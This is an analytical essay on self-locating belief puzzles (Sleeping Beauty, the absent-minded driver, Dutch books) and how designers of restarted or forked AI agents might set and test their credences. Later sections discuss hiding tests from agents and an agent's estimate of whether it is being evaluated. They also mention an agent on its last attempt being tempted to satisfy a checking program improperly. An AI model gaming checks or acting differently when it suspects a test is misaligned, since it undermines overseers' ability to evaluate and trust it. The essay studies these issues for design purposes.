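Philosophers have also used decisions to argue about the credences themselves. One difficulty is that a bet can become attractive without any new information. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) imagine a car that leaves the highway at each of two exits with probability 1/2, carrying a passenger who can't tell the exits apart. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip, the probability of that is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger's probability is 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average.

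The passenger knows in advance that this will happen but is not being inconsistent, because "buy at every exit" is a different plan from "buy one ticket now". If the car passes both exits, the passenger ends up with two winning tickets. Buying at every exit has an expected gain of $5 over the whole trip. A credence of 1/3 leads to the right decision about this plan, since the passenger reaches 1.5 exits on average and expects to gain $3.33 at each.

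Halfers do worse with repeated offers. In 1997 Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that someone who divides the probability of each course of events among its decision points would accept a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one such point and loses $1 if there are two. Because they would accept it at every decision point, they would gain $1.10 or lose $2, with equal probability.

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock developed this kind of example into a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one although together they are certain to lose money. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) reviews his argument and those that followed. To use illustrative amounts, suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $13 on heads, which anyone with credence 1/2 accepts. Every time she wakes, he offers her a bet that wins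 $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails, which a causal halfer accepts. A causal halfer therefore loses $2 in all after heads and $5 after tails.

A halfer can avoid the loss by reasoning evidentially. If Beauty accepts the bet on waking, she probably accepts it on every waking, which would cost her $20 after tails, so she declines. Kai Draper and Joel Pust discussed this defence in 2008. It doesn't protect a Beauty who follows Lewis's rule if the bookmaker makes only one offer, after she has learned that it is Monday. Her credence in heads is then 2/3, so she accepts a bet that wins $9 on heads and loses $15 on tails. If she also took a Sunday bet that wins $12 on tails and loses $10 on heads, she loses $1 in total on heads and $3 on tails.

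Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that thirders are open to a Dutch book if they reason evidentially. Suppose an evidential thirder is offered a bet at each waking that wins $10 on tails and loses $30 on heads. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if the coin lands tails, so she accepts, though the bets lose $5 per experiment on average. Adding a Sunday bet that wins $27 on heads and loses $23 on tails guarantees a loss of $3.

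In 2015 Conitzer constructed a Dutch book that works against evidential reasoners even if they are halfers, though after Briggs evidential halfers could seem as safe as causal thirders. He explains the idea with a simpler game. In a software version, a harness is equally likely to start one run labelled red, one run labelled blue, or one of each. Each run chooses left or right. Left pays 3 if the run is alone and right pays 2 if it is not; otherwise the run earns nothing. Always choosing left earns 2 per game on average, and always choosing right earns 1.33.

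A run that reads "red" gives credence 1/2 to being alone under the existence rule. If it treats its choice as evidence about the blue run, which faces the same problem with the colours swapped, it expects right to earn 4 when there are two runs. Its expected winnings are then 2 for right and 1.5 for left, so it mistakenly chooses right. A causal thirder has the same credence but counts only its own winnings, so it compares 1 with 1.5 and chooses left. An evidential agent avoids the mistake in this game only if it doesn't treat its choice as evidence about runs with other labels, which is how Tewolde and colleagues define evidential reasoning. That restriction is hard to defend if two runs differ only in the colour of a label.

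### Whether bets can settle the credence

James Shaw argued the other way in 2013, with a game in which thirders earn less. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses left or right each time. Always pressing left earns $400 after heads and $100 after tails, while always pressing right earns $200 either way. Under Shaw's rules for mixed choices, a causal thirder expects a single press of right to gain $20, whatever she does on the other days. She therefore always presses right and earns $200, although always pressing left would earn $250 on average.

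Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times. She earns $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses right once, nothing if she does so twice and $100 if she does so three times. Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. If she presses left on those days, pressing right today raises her total from $200 to $300. If she presses right on those days, pressing right today raises her total from nothing to $100. So she always presses right and earns $100, although always pressing left would have earned her $200.

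Beauty's difficulty is coordination. Her credences can't be the cause, because nobody doubts that each day has probability 1/3. The difficulty also depends on her certainty that the other two choices match each other. If she can randomize, her best policy is to press right about 15% of the time, which earns about $221, and a causal reasoner has no reason to depart from it.

Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads with probability 99%. After heads Beauty plays the same game, and after tails she earns $100 for each press of left. With the correct credence she always presses right and averages $99. If she mistakenly believed that tails had probability 99%, she would always press left and average $201. Her false belief earns her more money, so earnings can't be a general test of credences.

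Conitzer makes the test fairer by restricting it to additive games, in which an agent's actions do not affect how many runs there are or what later runs know, and each action adds its own amount to the total. He proves that a causal thirder always earns the highest possible average total in an additive game, and that a causal halfer sometimes does not. Suppose that at each waking, left pays 3 if the coin landed heads and right pays 2 if it landed tails. A halfer compares 1.5 with 1 and always chooses left, which earns an average of 1.5 per experiment. Always choosing right would earn 2. The theorem also implies that a causal thirder is safe from Dutch books, provided that she knows the bets in advance, her choices don't influence other bets, and the bookmaker makes the same offer at wakings she can't distinguish. Some Dutch book arguments violate the last condition by making an offer only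 on Monday, which would tell her the day.

Even so, Conitzer doubts that the theorem settles the credence. A halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs and need not care about the average she would have wanted on Sunday. Conitzer also considers a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and gets her reward immediately, in chocolate. Her choices would match her beliefs, but he suspects that we could not learn much more from such a restricted case than from the original puzzle.

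The halfer's reply has less force for software, because a company that deploys an agent pays for what all its runs do and wants the highest total payoff across them. For additive decisions, such as whether each run should buy $1 of paid data, the designers have good reason to build in thirder credences with causal reasoning. This reason is practical, so a philosopher could accept it and remain a halfer about Beauty.

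### Adding the gains or averaging them

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does not use the disputed credence. An agent identifies every decision linked to its own, keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, and chooses as if it controlled all the linked decisions.

Suppose a fair coin leads to one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails, and each copy can buy a ticket for x that pays 1 on tails. If the copies care about the sum of their gains, buying is worth −x on heads and 2(1 − x) on tails. The expected value is 1 − 3x/2, so they should pay up to 2/3. If they care about the average gain per copy, buying is worth −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, so they should pay up to 1/2. The copies bet like thirders in the first case and like halfers in the second, although in both cases they give tails a probability of 1/2.

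In software, the company's accounts often show which case applies. If both copies buy with the company's money, their gains and losses add up. If the harness generates two outputs on tails, discards one at random and carries out only the purchase in the other, the company buys one ticket however the coin lands, so 1/2 is the right limit.

The restored agent with a plan that is sound with probability 0.7 can use the same method. The agent gains G from a single attempt if the plan is sound, and loses L on each of two passes if it is unsound. Always trying is better than never trying if 0.7 × G exceeds 0.6 × L. Suppose G is $100 and L is $150. Trying then loses $20 per task on average, so the agent should not try the plan. The thirder's credence of 0.54 leads to the same comparison if each run counts only the gain or loss from its own pass. A run that started from the designers' 0.7 and counted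 a single loss would compare $70 with $45 and try the plan.

This decision is not additive, because a second pass happens only if the first run tried the plan and failed. As with the driver, randomizing helps. An agent that tries the plan 28% of the time earns about $3.50 per task. Telling the agent which pass it is on helps much more, because it can then try the plan once and drop it after a failure, which earns $25.

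### Runs that cannot coordinate

When a harness runs the best policy from the instructions, the runs coordinate automatically. If each run must work out what to do, it must also guess which of several stable policies the others will choose. The usual treatment, which goes back to Aumann and colleagues, assumes they all choose the same one. Cremin (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty Loses Her Magic Psychic Powers*, drops this assumption and studies an agent that reasons step by step towards a choice. At each step, the agent responds to its uncertainty about the other runs by either averaging over the possibilities or planning for the worst case.

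The game with options A and B shows why the response matters. A run that gives equal credence to the three stable policies assigns probability 4/9 to the other run choosing A. The expected value is then 0.89 for A and 0.56 for B, so the run chooses A. A run that maximizes its worst-case average chooses A with probability 1/3, which guarantees an average of 2/3 whatever the other run does. If both runs do this, they average a third of what they would get by both choosing A.

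Cremin also compares two ways of repeating the steps. If the agent keeps its earlier answers and adds each new one, the reasoning always converges. If each answer replaces the last, the reasoning may cycle. This could happen, for example, when two runs earn something only by choosing differently. A run that expects A answers B, realizes that the other will also answer B, and goes back to A.

Runs in that position need something that distinguishes them. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) model the driver's two decisions as separate events governed by one shared rule, with a fresh random draw each time. An agent can also make one random draw at the start and base all its later decisions on it, but every run then needs access to the result. In software, the harness can draw a number and write it into every context.

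Different labels can be even more useful, even if they say nothing about position. Suppose the harness marks one review point red and the other blue, in random order. The agent still doesn't know which point comes first, but it can follow the policy "continue on red, release on blue". It earns 4 if red comes first and 0 if blue does, so it averages 2, well above the 4/3 it could earn without labels. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that two independent agents in the driver's position could reach the same average if one always exits and the other always continues. The two labels have to differ, since independently drawn colours would be no better than a coin toss at each point. An agent can therefore have good reason to act on a meaningless session ID, even though such an ID gave it no reason to change its credences in the earlier cases.

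Coordination is harder against an opponent. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer who chooses to shoot left or right before the whistle, then chooses again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The shot succeeds only if the choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If the footballer always shoots to one side, the goalkeeper will learn to dive there. If the footballer flips a coin for each choice, half the shots will fail because the choices differ. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because for every pair of strategies at least one player could gain by changing strategy alone. Using one random draw for both choices restores an equilibrium, but the shared draw is a form of memory. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) instead uses a weaker notion of stability, extending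 Piccione and Rubinstein's causal approach to several players. Policies that are stable in this sense always exist.

### Agents that watch simulations of themselves

Uncertainty about which run one is in can also help agents cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1.

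Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine two AI agents that first watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game. If only the real agents watch a simulation, they know that they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they choose, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device doesn't run the simulation and the agents must act at once. Only the real agents' choices count toward the payoffs.

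An agent that has watched a chain of 40 simulations may be real, or it may be in a longer chain that someone else is watching. Of all the chains with at least 40 simulations, 1% have exactly 40, so its credence that it is real should be 1%. The thirder rule and the existence rule agree about this, because no chain contains two pairs of agents that have watched the same number of simulations. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. Each should then cooperate, because defecting now gains it 2 in the 1% of cases where it is real but loses it 2 in the other 99%, where the real agents eventually see the defection and defect.

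Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a fixed end, where the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation. The equivalence also holds from the point of view of an agent that doesn't know which level it is on. The arrangement also shares the drawbacks of repeated games, since agents could use the same threat to sustain unfair outcomes. For example, an agent could demand to exploit the other side whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, and punish it for refusing.

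### Choosing policies without self-locating credences

Since the best policy doesn't refer to any credence about position, some people propose to drop such credences. Dai suggests that the driver should remember or recompute the plan that was best at the start and follow it at each exit. Updateless decision theory, which Dai helped to develop, generalizes this: an agent chooses the policy that looks best in advance and doesn't revise it based on where it finds itself. Dai points out that following the best initial plan is simpler than the method of Aumann and colleagues, which can select several policies when only one is best, and selects none if the driver can't randomize. In the paper that introduced the paradox, Piccione and Rubinstein had already called commitment to the best advance policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

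*Against Self-Location* (2024) supports the proposal in a different way. It distinguishes cases in which all the positions a person might occupy belong to one possible world from cases in which each belongs to a different world, and argues that rationality does not require any particular credences in the first kind. Two branches of a session that certainly forked would be a case of the first kind. An agent could then decline to say how likely it is to be the original and still choose well.

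The driver also can't use his credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit to work out how often to continue, because that credence depends on his continuing two thirds of the time. Someone who replied to Dai's post made this point and concluded that the driver must choose a policy before calculating the probability.

*Sleeping Newcomb* (Cremin, 2026) connects the conflict between planning and local reasoning with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in a box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller sum behind. Cremin shows that an agent that can commit to a plan behaves exactly like one that cannot commit but wrongly believes that its choice controls what the other runs do. Randomizing always removes the conflict for a single agent, but the conflict can remain when there are several agents that wake different numbers of times.

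A comment under Dai's post concedes that updateless decision theory gives the right answers but finds it unsatisfying as an account of belief, since it never uses the probability of being at the first exit. Conitzer, writing about the design of AI systems, argues that separating belief from choice helps in complex settings. A designer can work out a policy in advance for two review points, but not for every context that a deployed agent may read, and the hardness results suggest that faster computers will not change this. An agent that knows it is probably on a second attempt can use this belief to decide whether to retry, how much to record and what to tell the user, even in situations nobody planned for.

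The two approaches can also be combined. Designers can deploy a policy, count in the log how often runs are at each position, and give the agent those frequencies as its credences. This removes the circularity, because the frequencies describe the policy in use. By Tewolde and colleagues' result, a causal thirder with these credences can then tell which small changes would improve the policy. The designers still have to compare whole policies from time to time, because two branches that always choose B will have accurate credences and see no small change worth making, although they would earn twice as much if both switched to A.

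## Choosing and testing the credences of a deployed agent

In a long log of Beauty's experiment, the coin lands heads in about half of the runs, but only about a third of the wakings follow heads. One way for designers to choose which frequency to use as an agent's credence in heads is to score credences for accuracy, as Kierland and Monton (2005) do in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*.

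### Adding errors or averaging them

Kierland and Monton use squared error. If Beauty's credence in heads is x, her penalty is (1 − x)² after heads and x² after tails. Squaring gives people a reason to state their actual credence. If the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the truth, a forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance of rain would expect a penalty of 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x for a forecast of x. This is lowest at x = 1, so the forecaster would do best to announce that rain is certain. With squared error, the best forecast is 0.8.

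As with the branches of a fork, the best credence depends on whether Beauty adds or averages her errors. After tails she makes the same error twice, so if she adds them up, the expected penalty for one experiment is

½(1 − x)² + ½ × 2x²

The slope of this expression is 3x − 1, so the penalty is lowest at x = 1/3. If she averages the errors within each experiment, the expected penalty is

½(1 − x)² + ½ × x²

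The slope is now 2x − 1, and the best credence is 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Expected total penalty | Expected average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Kierland and Monton think Beauty may reasonably use either the total or the average. If the second waker is a copy, they recommend the average, because Beauty need not care about another person's errors. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, points out that if Beauty uses the total for a second waking and the average for a copy, her credence is 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, although the cases differ only in whether the two wakers are the same person. Builes thinks that facts about personal identity should not affect what anyone believes, and recommends the average in both cases.

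A company can also avoid the problem by adding up the errors of all its runs, without asking which belong to the same agent. Like averaging, this method is impersonal, and it gives a credence of 1/3 for both restarts and forks.

Builes also argues that someone who cares only about their present error should average error across wakings, because they don't know which waking they are in. But the calculation weights heads and tails at 1/2 each, which thirders reject. A thirder who cares only about her present error gives tails a weight of 2/3, so her best credence in heads is 1/3. The argument therefore works only for people who are already halfers.

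### Training a forecaster on a log

The same choice arises when engineers train a program to forecast, from the information available in a run, whether its task will take one run or two. If every run is one training example and the program minimizes squared error, the probability it gives to two runs approaches the share of runs that belong to two-run tasks. If the engineers divide each run's weight by the number of runs its task took, that probability approaches the share of tasks that take two runs.

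Weighting by task causes a mistake once the program can see the attempt number. If half of 1,000 tasks take one run and half take two, the log contains 1,000 first attempts, 500 of them on one-run tasks. On a first attempt, the program should therefore forecast a probability of 1/2 that the task takes one run. With task weights, the 500 first attempts on two-run tasks count half as much, so the program learns to forecast 500/750, or 2/3. Lewis's rule gives the same figure for heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

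A forum post from February 2025, *Sleeping Beauty*, distinguishes three further ways to combine the errors in a log of several experiments. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, for example, Beauty wakes three times, and the simplest method adds her three errors. Training software usually divides the sum by the number of examples in the whole log. With two experiments, the best credence in heads is then 5/12, the same as in Bostrom's hybrid model, and it approaches 1/3 as the log grows.

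Weighting by run also has a practical weakness. If one task out of 1,000 gets stuck in a loop and takes 10,000 runs while the others take one each, that task supplies 91% of the training examples. Engineers can guard against this by counting tasks to estimate how often each kind occurs, then multiplying by the number of runs each kind takes.

### When the best rule departs from the evidence

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. Like Ackermans, he holds that being awake rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. But he sides with halfers about her credence, because he denies that people should simply match their beliefs to their present evidence. He asks which rule Beauty should adopt on Sunday for updating her Sunday beliefs when she wakes,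 if she wants the new beliefs to be as accurate as possible.

Someone who never lost information would carry their Sunday beliefs forward by a day, and would wake with credence 1/2 in heads and certainty that it was Monday. This is a bad rule for Beauty, because after tails she would also be certain on Tuesday that it was Monday. Schwarz therefore scores both wakings after tails, giving each a weight of 1/4 and the single waking after heads a weight of 1/2. The best credences are then 1/2 in heads and 3/4 in Monday.

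Designers are in the position of Beauty on Sunday, since they choose how runs that do not exist yet will form their beliefs. But Schwarz's result depends on his weights. If every waking counts equally, the same method gives 1/3. The forecaster that weights by task uses the same weights as Schwarz, who accepts that, with these weights, a Beauty who learns at once that it is Monday should give heads a credence of 2/3.

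He has two main reasons for not counting every waking equally. The first, his objection from the case of forks, is that a credence should not be certain to rise whatever one learns. The second is that a total score depends on how many people there are as well as on how accurate their beliefs are. If accurate beliefs earn points, it is better to split into many people with poor beliefs than to remain one person with excellent beliefs, and if errors lose points, it is better to remain one person with poor beliefs than to become many with excellent ones.

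The second reason does not affect designers choosing a credence for an existing harness, because their choice does not change the number of runs. It would matter if they used the total penalty to compare harnesses. A harness that gave up after one attempt would make fewer errors than one that retried, but only because it ran less. The first reason is more serious, and it applies to the thirder rule however anyone arrives at it.

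### A procedure for designers

Designers can put the pieces together in four steps.

1. List the hypotheses about the system that could change what the agent should do, and estimate from the log what share of tasks falls under each.
2. For each hypothesis, estimate how many runs per task would see what the agent sees now.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each hypothesis, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
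4. Compare whole policies by adding up the costs and gains of all the runs, and give the agent the best policy.

The first three steps apply the thirder rule. The fourth is needed because a run can have the right credences and still choose badly. Schwarz describes a deal that Beauty can accept whenever she wakes. After heads, accepting costs her $9. After tails, she gains a total of $6, but only if she accepts on both days. A causal thirder who is sure that she accepts on the other day expects to gain 2/3 × $6 − 1/3 × $9, or $1, so she accepts. Yet always accepting loses $1.50 per experiment on average.

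As an example of the procedure, suppose a museum uses an agent to transcribe handwritten catalogue cards. A checking program examines each transcription, and if it rejects one, a supervising program restarts the agent without memory, up to 20 runs per card. A few cards trigger a fault that makes the checking program reject every transcription of them, and these cards go to a member of staff after the twentieth run. The invented log covers 1,000 cards.

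| Kind of card | Cards | Runs per card | Cards with a clear image | Runs that see a clear image | Credence on seeing a clear image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 1 | 800 | 800 | 0.80 |
| Hard to read | 80 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggers the fault | 20 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.20 |

An agent that opens a clear image should be 20% confident that its card triggers the fault, although only 10 of the 810 cards with clear images do. Lewis's rule and the existence rule both give 1.2%, because the agent sees the same image in every run on a given card.

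Each transcription costs $1 of computing time. Before transcribing, the agent can spend $1 on a test that shows whether the card triggers the fault. If the card does, the agent passes it to the staff at once. The next table shows what the 810 clear cards cost under four policies.

| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Never test | $1,000 |
| Always test | $1,610 |
| Test at random in 7% of runs | $965 |
| Test only on the second attempt, if the agent knows its attempt number | $820 |

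Suppose a run assumes that no other run tests. If its card triggers the fault, an average of 10.5 transcriptions remain, including its own, so the test is worth 0.2 × $10.50, or $2.10, and costs $1. If every run reasons this way, the museum pays $1,610. A causal halfer with a credence of 1.2% values the test at 13 cents and never runs it. Comparing policies shows that it is best to test occasionally, and the harness can make the random draw that decides whether a run tests.

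The credence then has to change with the policy. When the agent tests in 7% of runs, a card that triggers the fault takes about 11 runs instead of 20, and the agent's credence in the fault on seeing a clear image falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The designers should repeat the first three steps with a new log after every policy change.

A later log also lets them check the figures. If the museum kept its policy of never testing and the proportions stayed the same, a forecast of 0.20 would have an average squared error of 0.16 per run, against 0.195 for a forecast of 0.012. But the 200 runs on cards that triggered the fault come from only ten cards, so they provide much less evidence than 200 independent runs would. If the next 1,000 cards included five clear ones that triggered the fault, the right credence would be 0.11, and if they included fifteen it would be 0.27. Designers should calculate the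 margin of error from the number of tasks rather than runs.

### Telling the agent where it is

Telling the museum's agent its attempt number saves more money than the best policy that doesn't use the number. The number is useful because a second attempt at a clear card happens only when there is a fault.

An agent learns less about earlier attempts from a timestamp than from a counter. If it knows the current time but not when its task began, it learns nothing about them. Even if it knows that the task arrived 40 minutes ago and that a run takes two minutes, it can't tell whether there were earlier runs, because the task could have spent those 40 minutes in a queue. A restored agent needs a flag that records that a restore has happened and why.

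The harness has to write this information after the operation it describes. Restoring a checkpoint resets any counter saved in it, so the agent would read "pass 1" on every pass and be certain of something false. A fork copies any earlier label into both branches. The harness can avoid these errors by keeping the count outside the session, as the execution records for restored agents do, and adding a new line at the start of each run. It should put the line where users and web pages cannot write, since otherwise text from either could convince the agent that it was on its twentieth attempt.

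Designers sometimes have good reasons to withhold the information:

- A safety test tells them little if the agent can recognize it.
- An exact replay has to feed the agent the original text, and a line saying "this is a replay" would change the text.
- A designer who restarts an agent to get an independent second opinion may not want it to know that there was a first. It might avoid the obvious answer, which is a mistake if the first run stopped because of a network failure.
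- An agent that knows it is on its last permitted attempt may be more tempted to satisfy the checking program by improper means. Here the designers can reveal the attempt number and keep back the limit.

The designers can estimate the cost of each of these choices. For the museum, hiding the attempt number costs at least $145 per 810 clear cards, the difference between $965 and $820.

Withholding a label is also not enough to hide a test, since the agent may work out its position from other details. A test that the agent cannot recognize guarantees only that the agent follows the same policy in tests and in real use, not that it behaves well. In the simulation problem described earlier, the tests looked exactly like real use, and the agent's best policy was still to misbehave almost half the time.

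### Hypotheses on which the agent runs very often

The main objection to the thirder rule is that it favours any hypothesis on which there are many runs. One illustration is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, a thought experiment that led Neal to doubt the self-indication assumption even though he accepts its answer to Sleeping Beauty.

Kierland and Monton consider a hypothesis on which the whole world splits into a billion duplicates every second. Anyone who gives it any credence above 0 and reasons like a thirder will soon be almost certain of it. Frank Arntzenius, a thirder, told them that he gives it a prior of 0, which no amount of splitting can raise. They find this unreasonable, because someone with a prior of 0 could not believe the hypothesis even if God announced it.

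Builes reports a similar case from Hannes Leitgeb. A chance event shortly after the Big Bang decides whether the universe expands forever or repeats its history endlessly. A thirder has to be certain that history repeats endlessly, provided the chance of this is not zero.

*Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, a May 2026 blog post by sphelps, describes a version of this problem. In a Claude Code session, sphelps asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that the conversation was part of an evaluation, and the model answered 0.35. It started from a prior of 5% to 10% and treated the question itself as the strongest sign of a test, since few ordinary users ask such things. As evidence against a test, it counted a real email address and memory files about earlier work, which a tester would have had to invent. This is a single transcript, so it does not show how such models usually reason.

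When sphelps asked how the answer would change under other conditions, the model put the chance of a test at 0.65 if the user's email address belonged to Anthropic, 0.55 if there were no memory files, and 0.10 if the conversation had begun with 20 turns of ordinary debugging. Then sphelps asked for an estimate based only on counting instances. The model guessed that testers send prompts like this one between 1,000 and 100,000 times a year and ordinary users between 10 and 100 times, which it took to imply a chance of about 0.999. It rejected this figure because the comparison should include only prompts with a context like its own, and settled on 0.45 after making that correction.

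The model described the correction as choosing a better reference class, but the thirder rule already requires that correction. The rule counts the runs in which the agent has its current evidence, including the email address and the memory files. The figure of 0.999 came from ignoring most of the context, so it shows how easily someone can misapply the rule rather than a flaw in the rule.

Neither number is reliable. The model's guesses are consistent with any ratio of tests to ordinary use from 10:1 to 10,000:1, which puts its credence of being in a test anywhere from 0.91 to 0.9999. To get from 0.999 to 0.45, it had to assume that contexts like this one are about 1,200 times more common in ordinary use than in tests, and it gave no evidence for that figure. Its consistency check was also circular. It subtracted 0.20 from 0.55 to recover its original 0.35, but 0.20 was the difference between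 those two figures.

Counts from a log would replace such guesses, and they also limit how high the thirder's credence can be. If a supervising program allows at most M runs per task, and a hypothesis holds for a share p of tasks, the thirder's credence in it cannot exceed pM/(pM + 1 − p), as long as every other kind of task has at least one run with the agent's evidence. For the fault in the museum's checking program, with p = 0.02 and M = 20, the limit for an agent that has just started is 0.29. The actual credence is 0.26, which is below the limit because the hard cards also take several runs.

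A log also rules out many hypotheses. If the imagined bug that restarts a task 10,000 times hit 1% of tasks, the company would notice it on its bill. An AI company could also tell its agents what share of sessions are tests. That wouldn't spoil the tests, because an agent that knows 3% of sessions are tests still doesn't know whether it is in one.

The reply fails for runs that no log covers. Anyone with a copy of an open model and a transcript can run the same context a million times, and no company can count the simulations that strangers might run. Designers could keep the credence low by choosing a prior for "at least N runs" that shrinks faster than N grows, but such a prior is hard to justify except by the wish to avoid the conclusion.

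The fourth step of the procedure helps here. If a stranger runs the museum's agent in a simulation, no real card is affected, so those runs don't make any policy better or worse, however many there are. The agent can follow the policy that is best for real cards without deciding how likely it is to be in a simulation. This works only when nothing the agent cares about depends on the runs outside the log. An agent that cares about what happens in a simulation, or about the consequences of failing a test, still needs to estimate that probability.

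### How current models answer

The forum post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) reports an informal comparison of seven models from early 2026, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty when asked for their personal view, and all said they would take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

According to the post, the word "personal" may have affected the answers, the models' stated confidence changed with the wording, and a proper study would repeat the questions thousands of times. Claude sometimes moved to the double halfer's position, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts defending it and being led through the argument.

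The agreement between the models is weak evidence that 1/3 is correct. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the questions from a 2020 survey of philosophers and found that they often agreed with one another where philosophers do not. Freeborn advises caution about calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role and may shift under pressure in conversation. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) also found that models understate the disagreement among philosophers, which they attribute partly to the models' assumption that specialists in a field hold very similar views.

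The post presents it as good news that models combine thirder credences with one-boxing. But one-boxing suggests evidential reasoning, which can lead to a worse policy when used with thirder credences, as in the driver's problem. It is unclear whether the models would make this mistake in practice, because their answers to famous puzzles may only repeat what they have read.

Hints in the prompt can also mislead models. *How Reliable Are LLMs* (2026) tested models on probability paradoxes and found that misleading suggestions reduced performance by up to 34%, with no model immune. A deployed agent reads many documents it did not write, and some may contain remarks about its situation, such as a user's confident but false claim that this is the first attempt.

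In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas and colleagues gave each model an identity in its instructions, for example that it was its weights or a character. They then had it rate on a five-point scale how much it would like to switch to each of several alternatives. The models consistently gave the lowest ratings to a deliberately contradictory description of the model as its weights. The researchers also found that changing the scale of a model's identity could alter its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

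An agent's instructions should specify what to count when it forms its credences. On the third run, a model that identifies with its weights may think of all three attempts as its own, while one that identifies with a single conversation may say that this is its first. *The Artificial Self* also notes that models readily claim to have made hidden choices that they never made. An agent's statement about whether it remembers earlier attempts is therefore a poor substitute for the harness's count.

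None of these studies compares a model's credence about its own position with a record of that position. Designers could make this comparison in their own systems by asking a sample of runs for the probability that the current run is the first attempt, then scoring the answers against the log. They could also check whether the answers change when they should not, for instance when the harness adds a random session ID or a user makes an unsupported remark about earlier attempts.

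Asking an agent whether it is in a test can change the right answer, though, as Claude Opus 4.7 recognized when it took the question as a sign of a test. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs are tests, and the harness asks the question in every test but in only 1% of ordinary runs. An agent that is asked should then be 67% confident that it is in a test. If the harness asks in the same proportion of tests and ordinary runs, the right answer stays at 2%, and the designers can score the agent's forecast against that.
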